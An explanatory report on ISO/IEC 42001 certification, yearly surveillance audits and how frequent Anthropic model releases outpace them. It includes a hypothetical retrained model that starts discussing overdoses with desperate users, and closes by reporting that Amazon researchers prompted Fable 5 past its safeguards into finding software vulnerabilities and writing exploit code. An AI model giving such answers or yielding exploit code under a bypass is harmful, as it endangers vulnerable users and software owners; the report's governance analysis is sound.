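# Yearly ISO/IEC 42001 audits and the pace of frontier model releases

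## How an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is granted and checked each year

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how organisations manage AI. A certificate lasts three years, and an outside auditor checks the holder about once a year. Frontier developers, the companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, release new models every few months and change existing ones between releases, often without notice.

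The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its AI. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, an outside firm that audits the management system and issues the certificate if the audit goes well. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks and approves the certification bodies. The audited organisation pays its auditor. In ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for anyone who certifies management systems, ISO (2015) acknowledges this payment as a potential threat to impartiality.

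Under those rules, a certificate demonstrates that the organisation has put its management system into effect, that the system conforms to the standard, and that it can consistently achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives. An auditor who confirms that a developer followed its release procedure has not tested the model, and a developer can fully follow a sound procedure and still release a model that misbehaves.

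A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A pinned version is a model name meant to refer to one fixed set of weights. An alias is a general model name that the provider redirects to newer versions over time. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. The serving configuration is everything around the weights that shapes output, including hardware, request routing, filters, default settings and the system prompt. A pinned version's behaviour can therefore still change, because the provider can alter the serving configuration without changing the weights.

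### The three-year cycle

Two standards govern how certification bodies work. ISO/IEC 17021-1, from 2015, applies to all kinds of management systems, from quality to environmental protection. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, supplements it with requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). Most of the clauses of both standards appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB). A certification body seeking accreditation must fill in where its own procedures meet each clause.

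Certification starts with a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditors read the organisation's documents and judge whether the design of its management system is complete enough to audit. This takes one to two days, and stage 2 typically follows four to twelve weeks later, according to Tamura (2025) in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an account from the certification body Schellman. Stage 2 takes three to nine days or more. The auditors look for evidence that the organisation does what its documents prescribe, mainly through interviews, records and watching people work. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to confirm that the organisation keeps to its own policies, objectives and procedures.

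Auditors record a nonconformity when they find that a requirement has not been met. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Before granting the certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity and accept the client's plan for correcting any minor ones. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. The people who carried out the audit cannot make the certification decision.

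The three years run from that decision. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit, which is a partial outside audit, in each of the first two years. In the third year, it must complete a recertification audit of the whole system before the certificate expires. If the management system, the organisation or its context has changed significantly, recertification may also need a new stage 1 audit.

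Yearly surveillance audits can be more than a year apart. The first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, but after that the rule requires at least one audit in each calendar year. If a developer receives its certificate in December 2026, surveillance audits in March 2027 and November 2028 would satisfy the wording, even though they are twenty months apart. In *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019), European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, considers an audit that slips from December into January. It answers that the certification body must treat the delay as exceptional and document the reason, and may not push back the following year's audit to match.

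### What a surveillance audit covers

Surveillance audits "are not necessarily full system audits", in the words of ISO/IEC 17021-1. Each one must nevertheless take in:

- internal audits (the organisation's own checks of its management system) and management review (top management's review of it);
- what the client did about nonconformities from the previous audit;
- the handling of complaints;
- how effective the management system is in achieving the client's objectives and its own intended results;
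- progress on planned improvements;
- continuing operational control;
- "review of any changes";
- how the client uses the certification mark and refers to its certificate.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the purpose of surveillance is to verify that the organisation is still running a conforming management system and to consider how changes in the organisation have affected that system. This is narrower than "any changes", which sounds broad enough to include every model update. An auditor who follows the stated purpose will ask about a new approval committee before asking about a new set of weights. Model releases are more likely to come up under operational control, where the auditor can ask for the file on a particular release and check whether the developer carried out the steps it had set itself. ISO/IEC 42001 itself governs what those steps have to include when an AI system changes.

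Every audit works by sampling, so ISO concludes that no audit guarantees complete conformity. According to Tamura, auditors assess the full framework and all in-scope controls from Annex A, the standard's list of controls, at the initial audit, but often only a sample at surveillance audits. In a hypothetical case, if a developer made forty changes to its models in a year and skipped the risk assessment for one of them, an auditor who drew five files at random would have a one in eight chance of picking the bad one. With three bad files, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about one in three. A good auditor would do better than random by asking for the riskiest releases. But the sample comes from the changes the developer has on record, so it cannot include a change that nobody registered.

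ISO/IEC 42006 adds several requirements for AI. The certification body must adapt its surveillance programme to "AI system issues related to risks and effects to the client", and justify the programme. This clause does not mention the public, though other parts of the standard do. The surveillance report must give the significant changes since the last audit, what became of earlier nonconformities, and the version of the statement of applicability, the document that sets out the controls the organisation applies. Neither the report's required contents nor the list above includes a test of a model.

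Auditors need some knowledge of AI, though not a great deal. Each must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and at least one year of experience connected with AI. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of an incident with serious negative effects on people back to the responsible part of the management system. This requirement is probably the closest the rules come to the behaviour of a model in use, but it starts from harm that someone has already noticed.

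A developer may also withhold information from the auditors. Before the certification audit, the certification body must ask whether the client has information that it cannot show them because it is confidential or sensitive. The clause gives as examples records on the design and effectiveness of controls, source code and raw data. ISO/IEC 42006 leaves the certification body to decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without the material. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until they have arranged access. For a frontier developer, the most likely examples would be test results for unreleased models and details of security measures, which are also among the better evidence of whether its risk process works.

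### How much time the auditors get

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to base audit time on factors including the complexity of the client and its management system, its technological and regulatory context, the risks of its products, its outsourcing, its number of sites and the results of earlier audits. The method for AI is more prescriptive. The contents list of ISO (2025) marks Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, on audit time, as normative, meaning that certification bodies must use it, and the next annex gives worked examples. A certification body may divide the resulting time among its auditors but may not reduce the total. It adds time for each nonconformity when the auditors need it to evaluate the correction.

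Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, which also issues certificates, describes to its customers how audit time is calculated. The calculation starts with a base time set by the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle. It then adjusts that time by percentages based on scores for business factors such as a regulated sector, the complexity of the AI systems, sensitive or high-risk uses, and arrangements with third parties.

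Headcount sets the starting point for the number of audit days, and NSAI's factors do not include how many models the client released in the period or how often it changed them. A developer that doubles its release rate with the same staff would presumably get the same number of audit days, and so half as much audit time per release, unless the certification body counts the faster pace as added complexity.

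Surveillance takes about a third of the time of the initial audit, according to Tamura, because the auditors sample instead of assessing everything. Tamura also gives ranges of two to five days or more for surveillance and four to eleven days or more for stages 1 and 2 combined. Those ranges put surveillance closer to half the initial time, so the one-third figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. On either figure, a mid-sized client can expect the auditors for less than a week, during which they have to cover the whole list above.

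### How a change can reach the certification body early

A certified organisation must report some changes between audits. Clause 8.5.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to bind its client by contract to report, "without delay", anything that may affect the management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. The clause's examples include changes in legal status or ownership, organisation and key staff, addresses and sites, and the scope of operations under the certified system, as well as major changes to the management system and its processes. The certification body must then take appropriate action.

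On a plain reading, a new model does not count as a change to the management system if the developer puts it through the release process the auditors already know, because only the product has changed. This is even clearer for a rewritten system prompt or a new way of routing requests. Oddly, the examples clearly cover the departure of the executive who signs off releases, but not the release of a much more capable model.

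Some releases would still have to be reported. A developer that rewrites its release process to get a model out has made a major change to its processes, and one whose model takes it into an activity the certificate does not cover has changed its scope of operations. A more ambitious argument is that these are only examples, and that the clause covers anything that may affect the management system's capability to meet the standard. A model whose risks the developer's existing methods cannot measure arguably does that. This is a fair reading, but it relies on the developer to conclude that its own controls have fallen behind, and to tell its auditor so around the time of a launch. Few companies are likely to read the clause that way unprompted. A certification body could settle the matter by requiring notice of model releases in its contract, but NABCB's checklist, which prints the AI additions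 beside the general clauses, shows no addition at 8.5.3 that would oblige it to.

Between audits, the certification body may also question the client, ask for documents, and review what the client says about its operations in promotional material and on its website. Frontier developers publicly announce most new models, so a certification body that follows these announcements would know of a major release the same day. It would not learn this way of a silent update, which is a change to a model or its serving configuration that users are not told about when it takes effect.

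Clause 9.6.4.2 allows the certification body to audit a client at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint, respond to a change, or follow up on a suspended client. The certification body must tell its clients beforehand under what conditions it conducts such audits. The clause sets no threshold at which a change makes an audit compulsory.

Anyone who thinks a certified developer has mishandled a change can write to the certification body, which must examine whether the management system is working and pass a valid complaint on to the developer. It must also review the recorded complaints again at the next surveillance audit. The complainant may hear the outcome, but the certification body decides together with the complainant and the developer whether to publish anything. For most complainants, the harder part is noticing that a model has changed and connecting what they noticed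 to a management system they have never seen.

A developer can ask the certification body to extend the scope of its certificate. The certification body then reviews the request and decides what auditing is needed, which it may do during the next surveillance audit. A new model may need an extension if the existing scope names particular products, but not if it covers the development of AI models in general.

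The certification body must suspend a certificate when it finds, for example, that the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or that the client refuses audits at the required frequency. The certification is invalid during the suspension, which in most cases lasts no more than six months. A client that does not resolve the problem in the time allowed loses the certificate or part of its scope. Anyone can ask a certification body for the status of a certificate, but the audit reports behind it are confidential unless the client agrees to release them.

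### Claims about products, and room for a different cycle

A certified developer may say that it has a certified AI management system, but it may not suggest that the certificate covers its models. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars the certification mark from products and their packaging. It also requires certification bodies to have enforceable agreements that forbid clients to imply that the certification body has certified a product, service or process. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certifying an AI product is a separate activity under ISO/IEC 17065, although ISO allows schemes that use both.

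Neither the length of the cycle nor the frequency of audits is fixed. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets an industry-specific certification scheme (a shared set of requirements and procedures for a particular kind of certification) set a cycle other than three years. The yearly audit is a minimum, and European Accreditation confirms that a certification body may be stricter. At the end of every audit, the team must confirm that the audit programme still suits the client or say what should change, including how often surveillance takes place. A certification body could therefore audit a frontier developer every quarter under the current rules. The obstacle is more likely to be commercial, since the client pays for the audits and can switch to a less demanding firm.

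The general rules do not look likely to change soon. The catalogue entry for ISO (2015) shows that a periodic review of ISO/IEC 17021-1, in which national members vote to revise, confirm or withdraw a standard, closed on 5 March 2026. DAkkS's *Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards*, a notice from Germany's accreditation body, lists the standards for inspection and for certifying persons and products, but not ISO/IEC 17021-1. The standard is also absent from the recent revisions described in JSA's *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), a July briefing by the Japanese Standards Association on the work of ISO's conformity assessment committee. The committee is addressing changeable AI in ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing assessment schemes for AI systems that is still in development. According to JSA, such schemes should combine product certification with other methods, including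 management system certification, because AI systems keep learning and changing.

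## What the standard asks of a developer when its AI changes

No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 specifically covers new or updated models. A developer that changes a model between outside audits has to work out its duties from nine general clauses and the controls in Annex A. The surveillance auditor later reviews much the same material. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, writes that surveillance audits focus on clauses 8 to 10.

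The standard's wording dates from 2023 and is still current. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the international text unchanged, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian adoption, uses the same edition.

| Clause | When it applies | What the developer must do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 Planning of changes | The developer decides to change its management system | Carry out the change in a planned way | None specified |
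| 8.1 Operational control | Any planned or unintended change | Control planned changes; review the consequences of unintended ones and mitigate harm as necessary | Enough to give confidence that processes ran as planned |
| 8.2 Risk assessment | Planned intervals, or a significant change | Assess the risks again | Results of every assessment |
| 8.4 Impact assessment | Planned intervals, or a proposed significant change | Assess the consequences for individuals, groups and societies | Results of every assessment |
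| 9.1 Monitoring | Times the developer sets | Decide what to measure, how and when; evaluate the management system | Evidence of the results |
| 9.2 Internal audit | Planned intervals | Check the management system against the standard and the developer's own rules | Audit programme and results |
| 9.3 Management review | Planned intervals | Have top management review the management system | Evidence of the results |
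| 10.1 Continual improvement | At all times | Keep improving the management system | None specified |
| 10.2 Corrective action | A nonconformity occurs | Correct it, find the cause, look for similar cases and check that the fix worked | The nonconformity, the actions taken and their results |

### Controlling a change

Clause 6.3 is one sentence long and covers only changes to the management system. It requires a developer to plan a change such as setting up a new approval committee, but it does not apply when the developer retrains a model and submits it to the existing committee.

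Changes to models come under clause 8.1, although the clause does not specify which kinds of change it covers. Most of it is about processes, but it also requires the developer to operate its controls on the AI life cycle, so the natural reading includes the models themselves. The clause sets no minimum size for a change, so even rewording one line of a system prompt is a planned change that the developer has to control. A second engineer's approval in the code-review tool might be enough, with the log entry as the record.

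Unintended changes are harder to deal with because somebody has to notice them first. If a routing error sends some users to an older model, clause 8.1 obliges the developer to review the consequences. The clause also requires the developer to control outside services relevant to its management system, which would include a cloud service that runs its models.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

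Clause 8.2 requires the developer to assess risks at planned intervals "or when significant changes are proposed or occur". The developer identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it finds a new risk that needs treatment, clause 8.3 requires it to select controls, and designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

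The impact assessment in clause 8.4 covers only effects on people and societies, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, expect organisations to do it before the risk assessment, because its results help them decide which risks to evaluate.

The trigger in clause 8.4 is slightly narrower than the one in 8.2 because it covers only significant changes "proposed to occur". Read literally, this means an unplanned fault calls for a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment, though that may just be clumsy drafting. On a very literal reading, the "or" in both clauses could also let a developer assess at fixed intervals and ignore significant changes in between, but an auditor would probably not accept that. *Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026) says the standard requires review and corrective action as data, models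 and use cases change.

"Significant change" is not among the 26 terms the standard defines, so each organisation decides what counts as one. The guidance in Annex B lists circumstances that may call for an impact assessment, including significant changes to the purpose or context of use, to the complexity of the technology or the level of automation, and to the sensitivity of the data. These examples rely on the same undefined word, and none concerns how a model behaves. A model could start helping with requests it used to refuse while its purpose, design and kinds of data stay the same. Annex A similarly requires a developer to specify requirements for "material enhancements" to existing systems without defining "material".

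ISO/IEC 42005, a separate guide to impact assessment, is more helpful. Its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), lists changes that should prompt an organisation to consider reassessment, including changes in the data used, the system's complexity, type or performance, its users and its operational environment. These would cover most model updates and many changes to the serving configuration. The draft also recommends doing both assessments before making the change.

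However, a developer can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following this guide. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the law firm CMS's summary of the version published in May 2025, notes that the guide does not require certification. CMS describes reassessment after such changes as required, but the final draft says only that the organisation "should consider" it. In March 2025 ISO/IEC also registered a project for a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001, which may say more about thresholds, though again only as guidance.

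There are decent reasons to leave the threshold open. The standard applies to organisations of any size and type, from a law firm that uses a transcription tool to a company that trains frontier models, and no single threshold would suit both. If a developer had to complete a full assessment for every small edit, it would probably soon start copying old assessments and changing the date.

A developer has to judge whether a change is significant before it does the assessment that would show this. ISO/IEC's draft suggests addressing this with a triage step, in which a shorter assessment determines whether a full one is necessary. This is probably the most workable approach for a developer that changes its models every week, provided that the triage includes running the changed model. A triage based only on the engineers' description of the change would miss side effects they did not expect.

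### Planned intervals and continual improvement

The standard does not define the length of a "planned interval". A developer that reassesses its risks at every release complies, and one that does so once a year may also comply if it judges that nothing significant has changed in between. A table by NIST, the US standards agency, matches its AI risk framework's task of determining how often to review with clauses 8.2 to 8.4 of a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001. A note to clause 6.1.1 allows an organisation to consider AI systems in groups, so one yearly assessment could arguably cover a family of models.

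The standard does not require an internal audit or a management review when the AI changes. The developer must consider how important each process is when it plans its internal audits, which is a reason to examine model releases often, but it can release three models between two audits without breaking any rule. In the management review, top management must consider trends in nonconformities, monitoring and audit results, and changes in the organisation's circumstances. A major release could come up under any of these, but the standard does not list releases. In practice, a developer needs a minimum of about one internal audit and one management review a year to keep its certificate, because the yearly surveillance audits cover both.

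Clause 10.1, on continual improvement, requires the developer to improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its management system. Better models can be part of that effort, because the standard's definition of performance includes results from using AI systems. But a clearer approval form could also count as an improvement, and the clause does not by itself require the developer to re-examine each model or make it better.

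Clause 10.2 requires corrective action only after a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, so harm alone does not trigger it. Much therefore depends on what the developer has written down. If its release criteria limit how often a model may give dangerous medical advice, and it releases a model that exceeds the limit, it has failed to meet its own requirement and must correct the failure, find the cause and look for similar cases. Without a written limit, the same model might not give rise to a nonconformity. Someone could argue that it does, because the standard's definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied", but that is harder to establish.

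### Testing, release, monitoring and logs

The requirements that apply most directly to the model are the controls in Annex A. A developer may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability, but a frontier developer would struggle to justify leaving out the controls on the AI life cycle.

Control A.6.2.4 requires the developer to define and document its tests, which the standard calls verification and validation measures, and the criteria for using them. The control does not specify a particular test or a pass mark. Under the guidance in Annex B, the developer should evaluate the system against its documented criteria and, if the system falls short, "reconsider or manage the deficiencies". The developer may reconsider even the performance requirements, so a failed test does not necessarily stop a release.

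Under A.6.2.5, the developer must document a deployment plan and make sure appropriate requirements are met before deployment. The guidance suggests requirements for test results, performance figures, user testing and management sign-off. It also notes that an organisation may deploy software and a model separately, which is relevant to a developer that changes its filters or routing but not the model's weights.

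A.6.2.6 covers a system in operation, including monitoring, repairs and updates. The guidance in Annex B recommends a process for updates that sets out the components affected, the schedule and what the developer tells users. It also warns that performance can change even if nobody modifies the system, because the incoming data can change. Annex B also recommends procedures for evaluating the type of change being made, and lists a rollback plan as an example of useful documentation. A silent update is poor practice under this guidance, but an organisation may modify the guidance to suit itself and need not justify leaving parts of it out.

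A.6.2.8 requires the developer to decide when to keep event logs, and at a minimum to keep them while the system is in use. The logs may hold evidence that a model has begun to misbehave, but someone has to decide what to look for in them.

### One change followed through the clauses twice

A hypothetical developer has an assistant that refuses too many harmless questions about medicines. In March, with its surveillance audit due in November, the developer retrains the model to refuse less often and keeps the model's name. The developer does not know that the retrained model is also more willing to discuss overdoses with people who sound desperate.

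The management system has not changed, so clause 6.3 does not apply in March. The certificate's scope is unlikely to be a problem either. Manimbo and Sigman say the scope names the AI systems it covers, and this system has the same name as before.

Suppose first that the developer's procedure treats any retraining that affects refusals as a significant change. An engineer registers the planned change, as clause 8.1 requires. In the impact assessment under 8.4, the team considers who could be harmed if the model answers more freely, and identifies users in crisis. In the risk assessment under 8.2, they rate this risk as unacceptable without treatment. Under 8.3 the developer adds a filter, and a manager accepts the remaining risk. The team writes a test with crisis conversations (A.6.2.4), sets a limit on bad answers and makes passing the test a condition of release (A.6.2.5). The first version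 fails, so the team retrains the model and releases it in April instead of March.

The developer also adds the rate of bad answers in real use to its monitoring under clause 9.1, using the event logs from A.6.2.8. In June the rate rises above the limit. The developer treats this as a nonconformity, so under 10.2 it corrects the filter, finds out why it failed and checks its other models for the same fault. Internal auditors examine the file in July (9.2). Top management sees the trend at its September review (9.3) and decides to add crisis conversations to the tests for every future release. This is continual improvement under 10.1, and because it changes the management system, the developer must plan it under 6.3.

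Now suppose the procedure counts a change as significant only if it involves a new model or a new kind of use. Clause 8.1 still applies, so an engineer registers the retraining, but as a routine change. Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 do not require an assessment until the next planned one, in January. The usual tests show that the model refuses fewer harmless questions and has lost no accuracy. It meets the release criteria, and the developer releases it in March. The monitoring under 9.1 measures response times, errors and user ratings, which all look normal. The logs contain the crisis conversations, but nobody has a reason to search for them.

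The developer has no limit on bad answers in such conversations, so it has no obvious nonconformity to correct under 10.2. In July, the internal auditor confirms that staff followed the procedure for routine changes. In September, top management sees nothing unusual and may satisfy 10.1 by improving the management system in some unrelated way. The model now discusses overdoses, which is arguably an unintended change. The developer would have to review it under 8.1, but only after a user complained or an employee noticed.

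The auditor could sample either file in November. The first contains two assessments, a failed test, a manager's signature and a corrective action. The second contains an approved routine change with its test results. Both developers may well conform to the standard, although the second developer's model has been giving dangerous answers for eight months.

A good auditor could question the second developer's threshold. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification body's note to its clients, says that at the initial audit the client must demonstrate that its assessment of AI-specific risks is relevant and appropriate. An auditor could argue that a procedure that ignores changes in refusals doesn't meet this requirement. The developer could reply that the standard lets it decide what is significant, and the auditor would have no definition to cite against it. More frequent visits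 would not settle the argument. LRQA normally makes surveillance visits every six months, so a client might also see an auditor in May, but the file would contain the same approval and test results.

### What a change process can and cannot catch

The best argument for the standard is that the first developer follows its procedure every day. The auditor reads only a sample of the files, but every registered change has gone through the procedure. Manimbo argues that many AI failures come from organisational weaknesses, such as unclear accountability and a lack of ongoing monitoring, and not from algorithms alone. Requirements for named owners, written release criteria and records address those weaknesses. Manimbo and Sigman recommend building the checks into the software pipeline that engineers use to develop and release models, which makes them hard to skip under deadline pressure. On this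 view, the yearly audit is useful mainly because it keeps the developer's own checks going between audits.

This is a good argument, and the second developer's case is consistent with it, since a better procedure would have caught the problem. But a change process catches only the problems its thresholds and tests are designed to catch. The second developer had named owners, tests, monitoring and records. It had no test for one kind of conversation because nothing in its procedure prompted anyone to think of it.

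ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill that gap. In Manimbo's words, it "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that no widely adopted standard fully addresses consistent performance or drift when developers retrain models, and calls this an open challenge. An auditor who suspects that a developer's tests are inadequate therefore has to rely mostly on personal judgement.

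### Four questions to ask about a change

Four questions help establish how fully a developer's management system dealt with a particular change. They are about the developer's procedures, so good answers to all four would not prove that the model is safe.

1. Did the developer register it as a change? Clause 8.1 covers every planned change, however small. If nobody recorded the change, it did not go through the procedure.
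2. Did the developer assess the risk first? Clause 8.2 accepts an assessment after a change has occurred, which is unavoidable with a fault. For a planned update, a later assessment cannot protect the people who have already used the model.
3. How did anyone detect the trouble? The developer's own tests, monitoring or internal audit may have found it. If users or journalists found it first, the developer was probably not measuring the right thing.
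4. When would the certification body learn of it? It could hear within days from the developer, a complaint or the news. Otherwise it would have to wait at least until the next surveillance audit.

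## Model releases between audits at Anthropic and Amazon

A planned release should be the easiest kind of change for a yearly audit to handle. The developer prepares it in advance, names it and announces it on the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example because it has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025 and publishes the date of every launch. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has announced the result of a surveillance audit and also sells access to other companies' models.

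### Anthropic's certificate

On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman had issued an accredited certificate for its AI management system. The announcement names no products or models. Anthropic presented the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, transparency towards users, and clear roles and oversight.

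Anthropic described "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Schellman certified the process for this testing and monitoring, but did not certify Claude's behaviour.

There is little public evidence of any audit since then. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes an ISO/IEC 42001 record "created or renewed" on 21 October 2025. That date could reflect a surveillance audit, but it more likely marks when Anthropic joined the registry, since the company's whole listing dates from the same day. In November 2026, Anthropic still named ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials it maintains for its commercial products, without giving audit dates. Schellman runs a directory where anyone can look up the status of a client's certificate.

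A certification body must suspend a client that refuses its audits, so Anthropic's continued claim to hold the certificate is decent indirect evidence that the first surveillance audit took place. It is not evidence that the audit found no problems, because auditors could have recorded several minor nonconformities and left the certificate in force, and neither company would have had to tell the public.

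Schellman must have made its certification decision by the day of the announcement, so the first surveillance audit was due by 13 January 2026 at the latest. The next is due by the end of 2026 if the first took place in 2025, or by 13 January 2027 if the first took place in January 2026. For simplicity, the calculations below use 13 January as the audit date each year, and an "audit year" runs from one 13 January to the next.

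### Nineteen models in 22 months

The launch dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and the retirement dates come from its *Model deprecations*. The count includes each model once, on the day Anthropic first made it generally available through its own developer API. It leaves out four Mythos models, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, as well as faster modes, price changes, launches on other companies' clouds and the return of a suspended model.

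| Launch | Model | Days since previous launch date | Days until next 13 January | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Feb 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | – | 323 | 19 Feb 2026 |
| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 87 | 236 | 15 Jun 2026 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 75 | 161 | 5 Aug 2026 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 106 | Set for 30 Nov 2026 |
| 15 Oct 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 90 | |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 40 | 50 | |
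| **By 13 Jan 2026** | **First surveillance audit due** | | | |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 342 | |
| 17 Feb 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 330 | |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 | 272 | |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 230 | |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Fable 5 | 12 | 218 | |
| 30 Jun 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | 197 | |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 | 173 | |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 39 | 134 | |
| 22 Sep 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 113 | |
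| 28 Sep 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 107 | |
| 7 Oct 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 98 | |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 33 | 65 | |
| **By end of 2026 or 13 Jan 2027** | **Second surveillance audit due** | | | |

Anthropic released seven models in the first audit year. By 10 November 2026 it had released 12 in the second, with two months left. The median gap between launch dates was 33 days over the whole period, but it fell from 55 days between launches in 2025 to 21 days between those in 2026.

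No model was both launched and retired within one audit year. Sonnet 3.7 was available for the shortest time, 360 days, and Anthropic generally keeps a model available for about a year. This result depends on the assumed audit dates. If Schellman had audited Anthropic in July 2025 and again in September 2026, which the rules allow, Anthropic would have launched and retired Opus 4.1 between the two audits. Schellman could still have asked for the model's file at the second audit, after customers had lost access to the model.

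Counting launches also understates how often Anthropic changes the serving configuration of models already in use. On 22 May 2025, it lowered the default top_p setting for all its models, which slightly narrows the range of words a model picks from. It said this was meant to improve answers and reduce errors when models use software tools. On 3 November 2026, it listed three existing models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, whose text now carries a watermark. Anthropic announced both changes, but neither appears in the table.

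### How long a new model waits for an audit

If a developer spreads its releases evenly over the year and the auditor comes on the same date each year, the average wait between a model's release and the next audit is about six months, half the interval between audits. The wait ranges from a day for a model released just before an audit to a year for one released the day after. If the gap between audits is twenty months, the longest in the earlier example, the average wait rises to ten months.

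Anthropic's actual dates give almost the same result as the simple model. The average time from release to the next audit was 172 days for models released in the first audit year, and will be 190 days for those released so far in the second. The average for all 19 models is 183 days, or about half a year.

When a developer releases models faster, more of them are waiting at each yearly audit, but the average wait stays the same. A developer that releases a model every 110 days has about three per audit. Anthropic's median gap of 33 days would mean about 11 per audit, and it had already launched 12 in the first ten months of its second audit year.

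Anthropic released seven successors to Opus 4, ending with Opus 5.5, at a median interval of 70 days. At that pace, a typical Opus model has already had two successors after the average six-month wait for an audit. By 13 January 2026, Anthropic had released a newer model in the same line for four of the first seven models, and by 10 November for eight of the next 12.

By the time an auditor finds a fault in a release file, therefore, many customers will usually have stopped using that model. The finding can improve the next release, which is the purpose of auditing a management system, but it comes too late to help anyone the faulty release has already affected.

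### What one or two files can establish

A surveillance audit covers much more than releases, so an auditor might look closely at only one or two release files. The table below supposes that staff skipped a required step in some of the 12 launches in Anthropic's second audit year. It shows the chance that a random pick of files would include at least one launch with a skipped step. The number of faults is hypothetical and is not evidence about Anthropic's actual records.

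| Faulty files among 12 | Chance of finding one by reading one file | Chance by reading two files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 25% | 45% |
| 6 | 50% | 77% |
| 8 | 67% | 91% |

As the bottom row shows, if staff had skipped the step in eight of 12 releases, an auditor who read two files would still find nothing wrong about one time in eleven. Two clean files therefore rule out little beyond an almost complete breakdown of the process. If only one file were bad, the auditor would need to read all 12 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

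Unlike the average wait, the share of releases that two files cover depends on the pace of releases. Two files cover two thirds of the releases if there are three a year, and a sixth if there are 12.

These figures understate the chance of detecting one kind of fault. They treat each lapse as separate, as when a team in a hurry skips an assessment before one launch. If the written procedure omits the risk assessment, every file will lack one, and a single file is enough to reveal the fault. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a missing step in the procedure, but not an isolated lapse. Even 12 clean files would not show that the developer chose the right tests.

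The auditor can copy the launch dates of announced releases from the public release notes and ask for the dated risk assessment behind each one. Checking 12 dates would take an hour or two, so the auditor could check them all even with time to read only two assessments in full. This would catch a launch missing from the internal records, or an assessment written after the launch and not backdated.

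The auditor also has a reason to choose a release that the developer regarded as minor. Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as an "incremental update" and Opus 5 as a "step-change improvement". A developer would almost certainly treat a step change as significant and assess it in full, but it might apply a lighter procedure to an incremental update. Reviewing an incremental update is therefore a better test of the developer's threshold for a significant change.

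### The interruption of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but by the night of 12 June it was unavailable to all users because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive required the company to cut off foreign nationals at once. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a short test message every minute, logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

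The directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic relies on safeguards to keep the most dangerous cyber capabilities out of general use, so a government would naturally worry about a bypass.

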